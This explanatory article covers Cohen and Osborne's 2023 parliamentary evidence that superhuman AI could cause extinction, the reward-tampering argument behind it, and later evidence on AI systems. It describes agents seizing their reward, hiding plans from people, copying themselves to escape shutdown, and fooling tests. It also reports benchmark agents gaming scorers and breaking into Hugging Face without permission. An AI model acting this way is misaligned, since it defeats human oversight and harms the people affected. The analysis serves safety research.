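# Osborne and Cohen's evidence to MPs that superhuman AI could kill everyone (January 2023)

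## What was said at the hearing and how the press reported it

On 25 January 2023 Michael Osborne, a professor at the University of Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people could cause human extinction. They were the first witnesses in the committee's inquiry into how the UK should govern AI. Cohen's remark that such a system "could kill everyone" made headlines in Britain and abroad. He made the remark halfway through the pair's evidence, which until then had mostly concerned definitions, bias, jobs and medicine.

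### The inquiry and the witnesses

A select committee is a group of MPs from different parties, appointed by the House of Commons, usually to examine the work of a government department. It takes and publishes written and oral evidence, and makes recommendations that ministers can reject. The Science and Technology Committee (later the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and "the Committee" from here on) launched its inquiry on 20 October 2022. In July, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had proposed a "pro-innovation framework for regulating AI" to deal with gaps and overlaps in the existing rules, as Computer Weekly reported in *Parliamentary committee launches inquiry into AI governance*. The MPs launched the inquiry to examine the white paper (the Government's formal statement of policy) that was due to follow, not because of extinction risk. They were worried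 about biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and unexplained decisions, according to the inquiry's official page, UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. They also wanted to know how people could challenge an automated decision, UKAuthority reported on the launch.

The deadline for written evidence was 25 November 2022. Five days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Such a model can write because it has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. When the MPs met two months later, those present already had opinions about ChatGPT.

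Osborne, now Maike but listed as Michael in the official record, was professor of machine learning at Oxford and co-founder of Mind Foundry, an AI company. She also co-directed an Oxford programme on technology and employment, as Mumby (2023) noted in *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI*, a news item from her college. Cohen was studying for an engineering science DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, and had published with Osborne on the danger he described to MPs. *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the interim report of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry, lists two joint submissions from the pair as evidence (GAI0046 and GAI0116).

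### The first 27 questions

In the official transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the MPs' first 54 questions went to Osborne and Cohen. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair, began by saying that he had asked ChatGPT to write three questions for the inquiry. Within two seconds it had produced one on ethics and transparency, one on jobs and the economy, and one on balancing innovation against protection, all very close to what the Committee planned to ask. The clerks thought it highly likely that ChatGPT had had access to the inquiry's terms of reference. But the questions were obvious ones, and ChatGPT probably had not had access to the terms, since the version then available could not search the internet and had little information about anything after 2021.

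Osborne told Clark that AI has no agreed definition, partly because the field covers so many kinds of algorithm and partly because nobody understands intelligence well, even in people and animals. The Government's working definition, based on adaptiveness and autonomy, seemed about right to Osborne, who wanted regulators to judge each application on its merits and to watch for firms that evade the rules by having a "human dummy" rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. Machine learning, Osborne's own field, uses statistical and other techniques to let a program learn from data. It had become so dominant within AI that Osborne was content to use the two terms interchangeably (Q14).

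Graham Stringer asked whether people should be frightened (Q5). Osborne expected rapid change and called prediction "a mug's game". In answer to Stringer's next question, Osborne listed bias, loss of privacy, military uses, social media feeds that destabilise society, and upheaval in the labour market as harms, but did not mention extinction. Stringer also asked whether AI might help decide which prisoners get early parole. Osborne thought it might play some part, since it was already making hiring and firing decisions, but only if a person supervised it, checked it for illegal bias and had some explanation of its decisions.

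The MPs then asked about the Turing test, which a program passes if people cannot distinguish it from a human. Cohen thought it was still a decent test, with some refinement. Osborne said AI was "very far from human-level intelligence". As evidence, Osborne said ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with only a pair of scissors and a sticking plaster, which almost any child could do.

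Dawn Butler asked about bias (Q10–13). One source of bias is the data, and Osborne cited a hiring algorithm at Amazon that favoured men over women with otherwise identical CVs, a fault the company had to admit in 2018. Clean data would not cure the problem, because an AI pursues the goals its makers state, which may not be the goals they want. Her illustration was a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for pulling a child out of the Seine and then began pushing children in. She offered the story as a point about bias, but the extinction argument rests on the same premise, and the MPs heard its conclusion some eighteen questions later.

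Butler then raised policing, citing a black man in the United States whom police had jailed for about a week over a robbery in a place he had never visited. She later named him as Randall Reid and linked his case to facial recognition. Cohen had not examined the algorithms police use, but he suspected that part of the problem was that models too crude to represent what is really happening settle on the simplest explanation, much as a prejudiced person does. He said the technical remedies he knew of tended to let some bias through when the trait to be discounted was poorly measured. Osborne called that sort of police use a no-go area, and said Mind Foundry did work with the Scottish police, but on lower-level tasks such as processing case reports and picking out relevant text. When Butler asked whether all datasets are biased, Osborne agreed that they are, because somebody has always decided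 what was worth measuring.

On jobs, Stephen Metcalfe said he had set up a parliamentary group on AI in 2016 because he was concerned that machines would replace his constituents, but he had not seen it happen. He asked Cohen for an example of replacement. Cohen could not name a case involving people, and instead cited the replacement of horses after the combustion engine. Osborne gave the example of fashion modelling. In 2013, Osborne and colleagues had estimated a 98% chance that it could be automated, and people laughed, but firms were now selling images of digital models to fashion brands. Still, Osborne mostly regarded the AI of the day as a collaborator that does not tire or get distracted.

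She was more cautious about AI in medicine than Clark seemed to expect. She did not think doctors should be using it for diagnosis yet, and recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had wrongly forecast in 2016 that radiologists would be out of work within six years. She thought the NHS could make better use of AI for dull administrative work such as processing letters. In the second panel, Manish Patel, chief executive of the healthcare AI firm Jiva.ai, told the MPs about a system that seemed to detect breast cancer from scans with great accuracy, until its developers found that it was reading one corner of the image, where somebody had already printed the result.

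In the same discussion, Clark suggested that AI would soon replace people rather than just help them. Osborne replied that AI might match people's abilities "even this century" and would then very probably exceed them by a wide margin, but did not consider the prospect immediate (Q21). Newspapers continued to cite this answer long afterwards.

### Question 28 and after

Tracey Crouch asked about "transformative AI", a term neither witness much liked. Cohen preferred "superhuman AI", meaning AI that does better than people across a broad range of tasks (Q25). He expected it to arrive if investment continued, but said, "I have no idea when it will come" (Q26). He thought it prudent to prepare for the possibility that it might come early.

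Crouch next asked about the risks that AI systems pose to their users and to people who encounter them in everyday life. Cohen answered that superhuman AI carried a risk of a different class, "that it could kill everyone". He was referring to agents, which are AI systems that choose actions to reach a goal rather than only make predictions. Developers can train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. Cohen compared this to training a dog with treats, and argued that a capable enough agent would take control of its own reward. Researchers call a risk of human extinction, or of a comparably permanent catastrophe, an existential risk. Aaron Bell remarked at Q41 that the pair's written evidence had used this phrase, so at least some of the Committee were probably not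 surprised by the claim.

Crouch thought Cohen was implying that the risk could not be mitigated. "No, it can," Cohen said, and Crouch replied, "Thank goodness" (Q29). He added that the danger did not extend to all AI, and outlined rules for the kind that worried him (Q29–34). Metcalfe asked whether people could not simply pull the plug, and found the scenario unrealistic (Q35–36).

When Clark brought Osborne back in, Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said and then turned to more immediate issues. Osborne said governments should decide which uses of AI are acceptable at all, as well as how to build the permitted ones properly, and gave police facial recognition as an example of a use to outlaw. When Stringer asked why, Osborne conceded that this perhaps went too far, but said a ban was at least worth considering because bias is so hard to remove. In the second panel, Katherine Holden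 of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, was more positive about the technology, though she too saw only narrow uses for it in policing.

Bell asked most of the remaining questions to Osborne and Cohen. He asked how realistic the "bleak" scenario was, and Osborne called it realistic, comparing the risk AI would pose to people with the risk people had posed to the dodo (Q45). Osborne then described an arms race between the United States and China and among technology firms (Q46–47). He had said earlier that Google was publicly willing to "recalibrate" the risk it accepted because of competition from OpenAI. Both witnesses then gave rough forecasts, and Katherine Fletcher closed with questions about game theory and whether an AI could be made to depend on its electricity supply.

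### The coverage

Most reports led with the risk of extinction. The Week summarised several of them in *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’*. The Times reported the testimony alongside a survey by a New York University team, in which more than a third of 327 scientists who work with AI found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The Daily Mail saw parallels with the film *The Matrix*. At the hearing, Metcalfe, a sceptic, had brought up a different film, *The Terminator*. The Telegraph said that advanced AI could take control of its own programming, which differs slightly from Cohen's description of an agent whose unaltered programming leads it to take control of its feedback.

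The most consequential reporting error was about whether anything could be done. TRT World's *Researchers warn AI could one day 'kill everyone'* (2023) opened with the warning that there would be "nothing humans could do to prevent it" without regulation like that for nuclear weapons. The sentence isn't flatly false, because it includes that condition, but a reader would not guess from it that Cohen had rejected the suggestion of helplessness as soon as Crouch made it, or that he thought most economically valuable AI could continue.

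*AI could kill off the human race* (2023), in Sri Lanka's Sunday Observer, reported that "they", meaning both witnesses, told MPs that superhuman AI could arrive by the end of the century. This is a tolerable paraphrase of Osborne's answer at Q21, though it sounds more like a deadline than his "might" and "this century". It is wrong about Cohen, who had declined to give any date. The article also called the hearing part of a Government inquiry, but the Committee's role is to scrutinise the Government.

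The comparison with nuclear weapons was misreported most. Osborne said that if countries came to understand advanced AI as a danger comparable to nuclear weapons, perhaps they could govern it in similar ways (Q45). Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament* attributed the comparison to Cohen, who had come no closer to it than an anecdote about physicists failing to foresee nuclear energy. The confusion may have begun when Osborne prefaced the remark with "as Mr Cohen said", referring to Cohen's hope for a shared understanding of the risk. The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* credited Osborne but dropped the "if", reporting the remark as a statement that AI "is as comparable a danger as nuclear weapons". The Week printed the same odd phrase, so the two probably drew on a common report. Tangermann's *Oxford Scientists Warn AI Could Be More Deadly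 Than Nuclear Weapons* relayed the Telegraph's account for the technology site Futurism under a headline that went further than either witness. Futurism also located the danger in AI "in the wrong hands", though Cohen's argument applies to any agent that is good at what its makers trained it to do, whoever controls it.

Some press quotations differ from the transcript by a word or two, which may not be the reporters' fault. They may have worked from the broadcast, and the official record may have tidied the speech. This cannot explain why some remarks were attributed to the wrong person. The Independent attributed Cohen's line about AI "outfoxing us geopolitically" to Osborne. Mumby's piece for Osborne's college did the same with Cohen's example of the dog and the treat cupboard, presumably confusing it with the dog in the Seine. The Week linked Osborne's judgement that the bleak scenario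 was realistic to Osborne's later remarks on the arms race, implying that the race was the reason. Osborne's stated reason was that AI is an attempt to capture the abilities that let humans transform the planet.

The trade press covered the rest of the session. Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom* gave a long and mostly accurate account of the evidence on competition among technology firms, the labour market, AI as an aid to human workers and the case for a flexible definition. It left out the extinction claim, which made it as lopsided in its way as the tabloids. Mumby reported the evidence on bias and routine work. *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*, in the university's student newspaper, Cherwell, named all four of the day's witnesses and quoted Osborne's phrase "bionic duckweed", meaning the habit of putting off today's problems in the hope that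 some future technology will solve them.

A few weeks later, after Fletcher referred at a February session to "long-term planning algorithms that are going to be smarter than us", Orlowski (2023) mocked the MPs' ignorance in *AI is not nearly as sophisticated as you think it is*, an article in the online magazine Spiked. The first half of Fletcher's phrase was close to Cohen's wording in January.

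## Why an advanced AI might take control of its own reward

Cohen answered Crouch's question about everyday risks with two analogies. A dog that works for treats has no further reason to obey once it finds the treat cupboard. Anyone who went into the woods to train a bear with a bag of treats would probably lose the bag, because the bear is strong enough to take it. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Cohen added that if an AI had the power to interfere in its own feedback, doing so "would actually be what its algorithm tells it to do" rather than a malfunction.

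Osborne's dog, which pushed children into the Seine so that it could rescue them, had a different fault. People still controlled the steak, but they gave it as a reward for rescues when they wanted children to stay out of the river. A better rule about when to give the steak would have solved this problem, which researchers call specification gaming. No such rule helps against a dog that is already in the cupboard. That is reward tampering, which means taking control of the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. People use "reward hacking" loosely for both, which causes confusion when they cite the behaviour of today's language models as proof of Cohen's argument.

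In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen objected that the term "specification gaming" makes the problem sound avoidable, as if a designer who thought a little harder could have specified the right reward. His own argument assumes a measure of success that nobody could improve.

### The box and the camera

In 2022, Cohen and Osborne published *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* with Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University. The paper analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. In the main example, a magic box measures without error how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, and displays the result as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the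 result as its reward. Nobody can write down the rules of the real world the way programmers can write down the rules of chess, so the agent must learn how its actions affect the number.

After a while the agent has a long record of rewards and two explanations that fit every entry. The reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Cohen calls the first explanation the distal model, because the box is far from the agent's own computation, and the second the proximal model. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the agent cannot tell from past data which model is right. An agent that acts on the distal model will try to improve the world, while one that acts on the proximal model will try to control what the camera sees.

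The agent could test which model is right by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the paper and not the box, as Cohen and Hutter explained in an article for The Conversation that The Decoder reprinted. The agent would then discard the distal model and pursue the number the camera sees. This result is certain because the program receives whatever the camera sees, but the agent doesn't know that beforehand. A cleverer arrangement of boxes and cameras wouldn't solve the problem, because every reward reaches the agent as some physical signal, and the idea that only the signal counts will fit anything the agent ever observes. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

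One of the podcast's hosts asked why people couldn't simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that he had seen no convincing way to turn a string of text into a program that selects actions as the writer intended, though he did not call it impossible. That reply looks weaker now that language models follow written instructions fairly well. But developers produce that ability partly by training on rewards, so it doesn't solve the problem.

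### Whether the agent would run the test

The argument needs four assumptions to reach tampering, and another two to reach extinction. Cohen went through all six with Hear This Idea.

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagined an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it must guess early what each game rewards, test the guess, and use what it has learned in its remaining attempts. Cohen accepted that a system could do a narrow job well without reasoning about what it is supposed to achieve, and he limited the claim to agents that act generally and learn new tasks as they come up.

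Cohen's second assumption is that such an agent plans rationally under uncertainty and so understands the value of information: it will accept a small loss now for knowledge that improves its later choices. He has himself designed a theoretical agent for which this assumption fails. But he claims that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce rational planners unless somebody makes a special effort to avoid them. This is more a forecast of what engineers will build than a theoretical result.

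Assumption 3 seems the most open to doubt. It requires that the agent does not start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one. Cohen conceded that a chess program would not meet this condition. "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler theory than one involving planet Earth and a computer that evaluates a simulated game, so the program would spend no time on the second. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers can add the proximal model with little extra complexity.

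A host suggested that designers could build in the right bias by holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the correction also has to reach the agent through some signal, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which fits the data as well as before. This model is slightly more complicated, though, and Cohen allowed that enough corrections of this kind might stop an agent from ever entertaining it. He said he would like other people to find out whether they would.

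Assumption 4 is that the test costs little. Some invented figures, which are an illustration and do not come from the paper, show how little it needs to offer. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 a step and has 1,000 steps left, so that carrying on as before is worth 600. It gives a 50% probability to the hypothesis that only the signal counts. A test takes one step. If the hypothesis is true, the agent earns 1 on that step and on every later one, or 1,000 in total. If it is false, the agent earns nothing on the test step and 0.6 on each of the other 999, or 599.4. The test is therefore worth

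0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 599.4 = 799.7,

against 600 for leaving things alone. For any probability p, testing pays when 1,000p + 599.4(1 − p) is greater than 600, which happens once p exceeds about 0.15%. An agent could be more than 99% sure that the box is what matters and still reach for the paper.

This calculation ignores the possibility that people will shut the agent down. If they might do so before it has earned anything from its test, the agent has to discount the 799.7, and a 25% chance of shutdown removes the advantage. A far smaller chance would deter an agent that started with only a 1% suspicion about the signal. Cohen thought a brilliant agent could usually devise an experiment that would sacrifice little reward. He also agreed that visible tampering would be a poor way to maximise long-run reward for an agent that people could still turn off. He therefore doubted that somewhat weaker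 agents would cause smaller catastrophes of the same kind.

### From tampering to extinction

An agent that has covered its own camera is useless but not necessarily dangerous. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news item about the paper, compares such an agent to a heroin addict, except that the drug would not impair it. The agent would plan as well as before, but now to protect the false signal.

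Assumption 5 is that the agent could find a way to gain secure control over its reward, which Cohen thought would in practice mean taking over the world. When one host observed that large, well-resourced groups of people have tried to do that and failed, Cohen agreed that it is hard. He also accepted that the assumption would fail for an agent that could not affect anything outside a sealed enclosure, and some of the safer designs he favours rely on this.

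Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest it is possible to win. Cohen found this pretty clear. It is clear for chess, where both sides begin with the same pieces. But people would begin a contest with an AI in control of the power stations and the armies, so the dispute is mostly about whether the AI could win at all, which goes back to assumption 5. The hosts also wondered whether other advanced AIs might hold the first one in check. Cohen replied that AIs trained on reward would have the same incentive as the first, which could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them. That is a good answer for AIs of that type, but it doesn't apply to AIs that do not pursue reward.

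Cohen thinks even a victorious agent would not stop at some point and leave people enough to live on, because the probability of keeping its reward never quite reaches 100%. More energy can always reduce the danger from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, as he and Hutter wrote in The Decoder. People need some of that energy to grow food. When a host asked about the resources this protection would use, Cohen said that people intuitively feel that using energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build this into an agent. The agent would use more energy if doing so raised the chance of a million years of perfect reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

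Capping the reward does not remove this incentive. The magic box's reward is already capped at 1, but the agent maximises the expected total, which rises whenever the chance of losing the signal falls. The cap does make the incentive very small. If the reward arrives once a year and the agent would lose all of it in an accident, Cohen's improvement adds a total of 0.9 of one year's reward over a million years. Almost any penalty for using energy would outweigh that. The designers would have to build the penalty into the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, because the agent would have seized the reward signal.

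Caution might also lead the agent to stop building fortifications eventually. Asked why the agent wouldn't rewrite its own code, Cohen said that once it was nearly certain of maximum reward, it would be less inclined to do things that had never been done before, since something might go wrong. The same caution could apply to some of the larger fortifications.

A short planning horizon makes much more difference than a cap. In the invented example, an agent with five steps left should run the test only if it assigns the signal hypothesis a probability above about 23%, and with one step left the threshold is 60%. Cohen called agents of this kind myopic and said that a sufficiently myopic one should not behave as he feared. He found it hard to imagine an agent that cared only about the next hour's reward trying to take over the world. But he was nervous about how far anyone could safely extend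 the horizon. An agent that could break the clock within an hour and a half might keep its hour from ever ending, so a horizon too short for conquering the world could still be unsafe if it gave the agent time to break the clock.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward at all

Everything above assumes that an agent trained on reward ends up pursuing reward. Alex Turner, who wrote a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, denied this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), though he had once believed it.

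Turner argues that reward changes an agent rather than giving it something to want. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button is what changes it, but it has no motive to seize the button because nobody has reinforced thoughts about buttons. It may even have a motive to avoid the button, since pressing it would turn the robot into a machine that cares about presses and lets the rubbish pile up. Turner compares this to people who know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and decide not to seek it out.

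Training selects the agents that collect the most reward, but it selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as tidy floors, so an agent may not end up aiming at reward itself. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet very few people try to leave as many as they can.

Cohen answered these points in the Hear This Idea interview. He suggested dropping the word "reward" and returning to the agent that keeps meeting new video games. The agent has to learn from some observation whether it is succeeding, and it must treat that observation as evidence about its goal. Because the observation is a physical event, the agent can interfere with it. In his terms, saying that a chess program "just wants to win" means that it has an enormous built-in bias towards the distal model. That would violate assumption 3, a possibility his argument already allows for. He called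 evolution a slow and fairly dumb optimiser that has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can train a system for situations that have not yet arisen.

Cohen's reply is strong for agents that must learn what people want from them while they work, but weaker for a system that learns its aims in training and then works without further reward. Cohen expected such systems to be of limited use in some settings, but that is a guess about the market. The two positions are less opposed than their titles suggest. In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay concerns "model-free policy gradient" methods, which push a system directly towards actions that scored well and give it no model of the world to plan with. Cohen's agent does plan with such a model. Turner grants that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which is defined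 to maximise reward, would kill people and seize its reward, but disputes that any real training process leads to something like AIXI.

Even if Turner is right, that would not make the button safe. A footnote to the essay includes a remark by Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner prompted the essay, that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it would not endorse.

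### Reward hacking in language models

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks that software can score, and the models often exploit the scoring. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lists several early reports. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 and something resembling it in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Palisade Research saw similar behaviour in models playing chess. The benchmark itself gives models tools for tasks such as running code and editing files, and counts how often they exploit the scoring. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning.

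The result is in the direction Cohen would predict, but it comes from one family of models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, calls the comparison suggestive and warns against pooling rates from different benchmarks, since they depend heavily on the task and on the software around the model. A model that finds a shortcut through a badly written test is also behaving like the dog by the Seine, and the exploit rate doesn't measure its motive.

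*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) bears more directly on the dispute between Cohen and Turner. The experimenters used written documents to change what models believed about a grader's preferences, then measured how far the models' behaviour changed to match. Models previously trained in reward hacking generally responded more strongly than unmodified ones. The documents never mentioned the particular exploits these models had learned, so the models had apparently acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, not just a few tricks. On one coding test, however, the gaps for the Kimi K2.5 models were smaller or even reversed, with wide margins of error, and the reward-hacking models had been trained to hack on purpose. The findings still count against the view that reward teaches only habits tied to particular tasks, although trying to please a grader is well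 short of trying to replace it.

One case happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the benchmark, and they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason agents stated for joining the attack was to learn about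 the scorer.

Agents that investigate where their score comes from, and take risks to find out, look much like the agents of assumptions 1 and 2. In other respects they don't fit Cohen's model. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which is odd behaviour for an agent that pursues only its own reward. They also misjudged the scorer and worked to get round a check that OpenAI had not set up. Above all, they focused on the software that marked them, and their actions, according to Greenblatt, only rarely seemed aimed at deceiving people. A long-term planning agent uses a learned model of the world to choose actions for their effects far into the future. Such an agent would focus on people first, because they can shut it down.

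Wijk and colleagues' inquiry did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, so it cannot settle whether the agents valued the score for itself. They had six days on OpenAI's premises to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. An evaluation also normally grades a model without training it. If that was the case here, the score was not a reward in Cohen's sense, only something the agents had learned to pursue.

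Breaking into another company's computers to learn about a score goes well beyond the Seine dog's trick and gives some support to Cohen's claim that a system pursuing a score may take access nobody granted it. The break-in is very weak evidence for assumption 5, because the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off.

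## Doubts about whether it could happen, whether it could be switched off, and when

An agent with every reason to seize its own reward is harmless if it can't. Most of the MPs' objections were about whether it could, and few addressed the argument that it would have reason to. Bell doubted that AI's successes would carry over to the real world, and Metcalfe assumed that somebody could always turn the machine off.

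### Whether AI could beat people outside games

At Q41 in the transcript of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, Bell, who had read the pair's written evidence, compared their fear to the one that the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory, might accidentally end the universe. He asked whether Cohen could realistically see AI being a problem of that kind in, say, the next 30 years. Cohen said yes. He granted that the two fears looked alike at first glance, but said academics had stopped worrying about CERN once they looked closer and were still worried about AI after doing the same.

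The comparison makes Cohen's case look slightly stronger than it is. Physicists could dismiss the collider fear with evidence, because cosmic rays had struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has a similar record for superhuman AI, reassuring or otherwise. The fear that has survived closer study rests on an argument, and Turner, for one, rejects a central part of it.

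Cohen also said that "many of the leading academics" shared his view (Q44). "Many" is fair, since more than a third of the scientists in the New York University survey that The Times set beside the testimony thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible. But the question was about plausibility, so the answers don't show how likely the scientists thought it was. A nuclear war might also leave survivors, and a scientist could agree with the statement but find Cohen's account of how disaster could happen far-fetched.

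More academics publicly took his side after the hearing. *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, a June 2023 article by Heaven, listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, among the signatories of a 22-word warning about the danger. The signatures show that the concern was respectable, but they also give no probabilities.

Bell asked whether ChatGPT had simply found the rules for writing poems and speeches, much as earlier programs had mastered chess. Cohen broadly agreed, and expected AI to go on mastering more complex domains. Bell then asked whether anything in nature was too complicated for it, and mentioned the uncertainty principle, which prevents anyone from knowing both the position and the velocity of a particle exactly. Cohen accepted only physical limits of that sort. He said people had once denied that heavier-than-air flight was possible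 "while birds were flying around them", and that human beings are just as plain an example of intelligence.

A bird shows that flight is possible, but not how to build an aeroplane or how long the work will take. Similarly, the human brain shows that human-level intelligence can exist, but not how much power over the world a greater intelligence would bring. On that question, Cohen told Bell that the only difficulty was grasping that artificial systems could be as good at outwitting people in geopolitics as they are in simple games. He added that nobody would want to stake their life on beating an AI at chess.

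Some twenty questions earlier, Osborne had weakened the chess comparison by telling Clark that a game "could not have been better designed for AI". The program gets the rules, can learn from a huge number of past games, and usually sees the whole board. Real work is messier, and Osborne warned the MPs not to read too much into AI's success at games (Q21).

Osborne still thought the bleak scenario realistic, and compared people's position to the dodo's (Q45). This is a better analogy than chess, since settlers and the animals they brought wiped out the dodo without meaning to. But it misses an important difference, which is that people, unlike the dodo, have a say in what threatens them, because they choose which machines to build.

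Evidence from outside games has built up since. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, had tested more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described them as becoming competitive with human experts. In parts of chemistry and biology they far surpassed experts with PhDs, according to MLex's summary of the report, *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working against a real company's computers, which lack the tidiness of a game. Osborne's caution about games is therefore now a weak objection to the claim that AI can do difficult things in the world. But skill at chemistry is weak evidence that an AI could succeed in geopolitics, where it would have to win people over or overpower them.

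### Whether people could pull the plug

At Q35, Metcalfe remarked that there was nothing artificial or intelligent about AI, then asked, "Surely we can just pull the plug?" Cohen replied, "Today, absolutely—we wouldn't even need to." But he said that something much smarter than people in every domain would presumably avoid raising the alarm while people could still stop it. If he were an AI with a devious plan, he said, he might start by getting onto the internet and copying his code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this a rabbit hole and an unrealistic scenario, and changed the subject.

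OpenAI has since built an off switch of the kind Metcalfe had in mind. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks every job in which the company's models run for research. Once somebody decides to intervene, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. Output also stops if the system goes down. The second feature is more impressive, because an agent could not escape the switch just by breaking it.

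The 35 seconds start from the decision to intervene, however, so the switch depends on the monitoring that prompts it. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reported for the French technology site Journal du Geek that OpenAI had reason to revise its procedures because an AI had got round its restrictions and an alert had not led to the expected stop. Control Room also works on OpenAI's own research machines, and could not stop a copy running somewhere else. During the July attack it was Hugging Face, the victim, that cut the agents off.

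Orlowski's Spiked article contains the best objection to the escape Cohen described. Orlowski wrote that malware can spread from server to server because it is tiny and easy to hide, while AI models are huge and need vast computing resources, so any server operator would notice one arriving uninvited and could turn it off. This is a real obstacle, and Cohen didn't address it in his brief answer. But an AI with access to money could rent the servers, in which case the operator would take it for a customer rather than an intruder.

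### What tests can show

Metcalfe preferred to ask about black box models, whose inner workings nobody understands well enough to explain their outputs. He asked whether regulators could at least check that such a model behaved predictably. Cohen said repeatability was worth looking for, but that "running it through a bunch of tests" would not help much against a true catastrophe (Q36).

He didn't say why, but his earlier answers supply two reasons. A system that avoids raising the alarm would behave well when it was being tested. A system could also behave well without being deceitful, just as a dog that has never found the treat cupboard is sincerely obedient, but you can't tell from this what it would do if the cupboard were open. Examiners cannot safely give an AI the chance to take over the world to see whether it does.

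Some invented figures show how much the first reason matters. Suppose examiners think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would slip up in one test in 100. After 300 clean tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.5%. Now suppose a dangerous model would suspect it was being tested in 96 of every 100 tests, and behave perfectly in those. It would slip up only once in 2,500 tests, and the same 300 clean results would lower the chance that it is dangerous only from 10% to about 9%.

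The figure of 96 comes from a real test. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being tested, according to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider that possibility without believing it, and one that does suspect a test may behave well because it would behave well anyway. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 is the dangerous model in the illustration.

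Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Its auditors used tools that read a model's internal activity, and linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the company had not said whether the awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. The 43% is hard to use without that information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

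AISI still finds monitoring useful, particularly where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But the trend is in the direction Cohen feared. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the institute, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says "Alignment is not solved", which means that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

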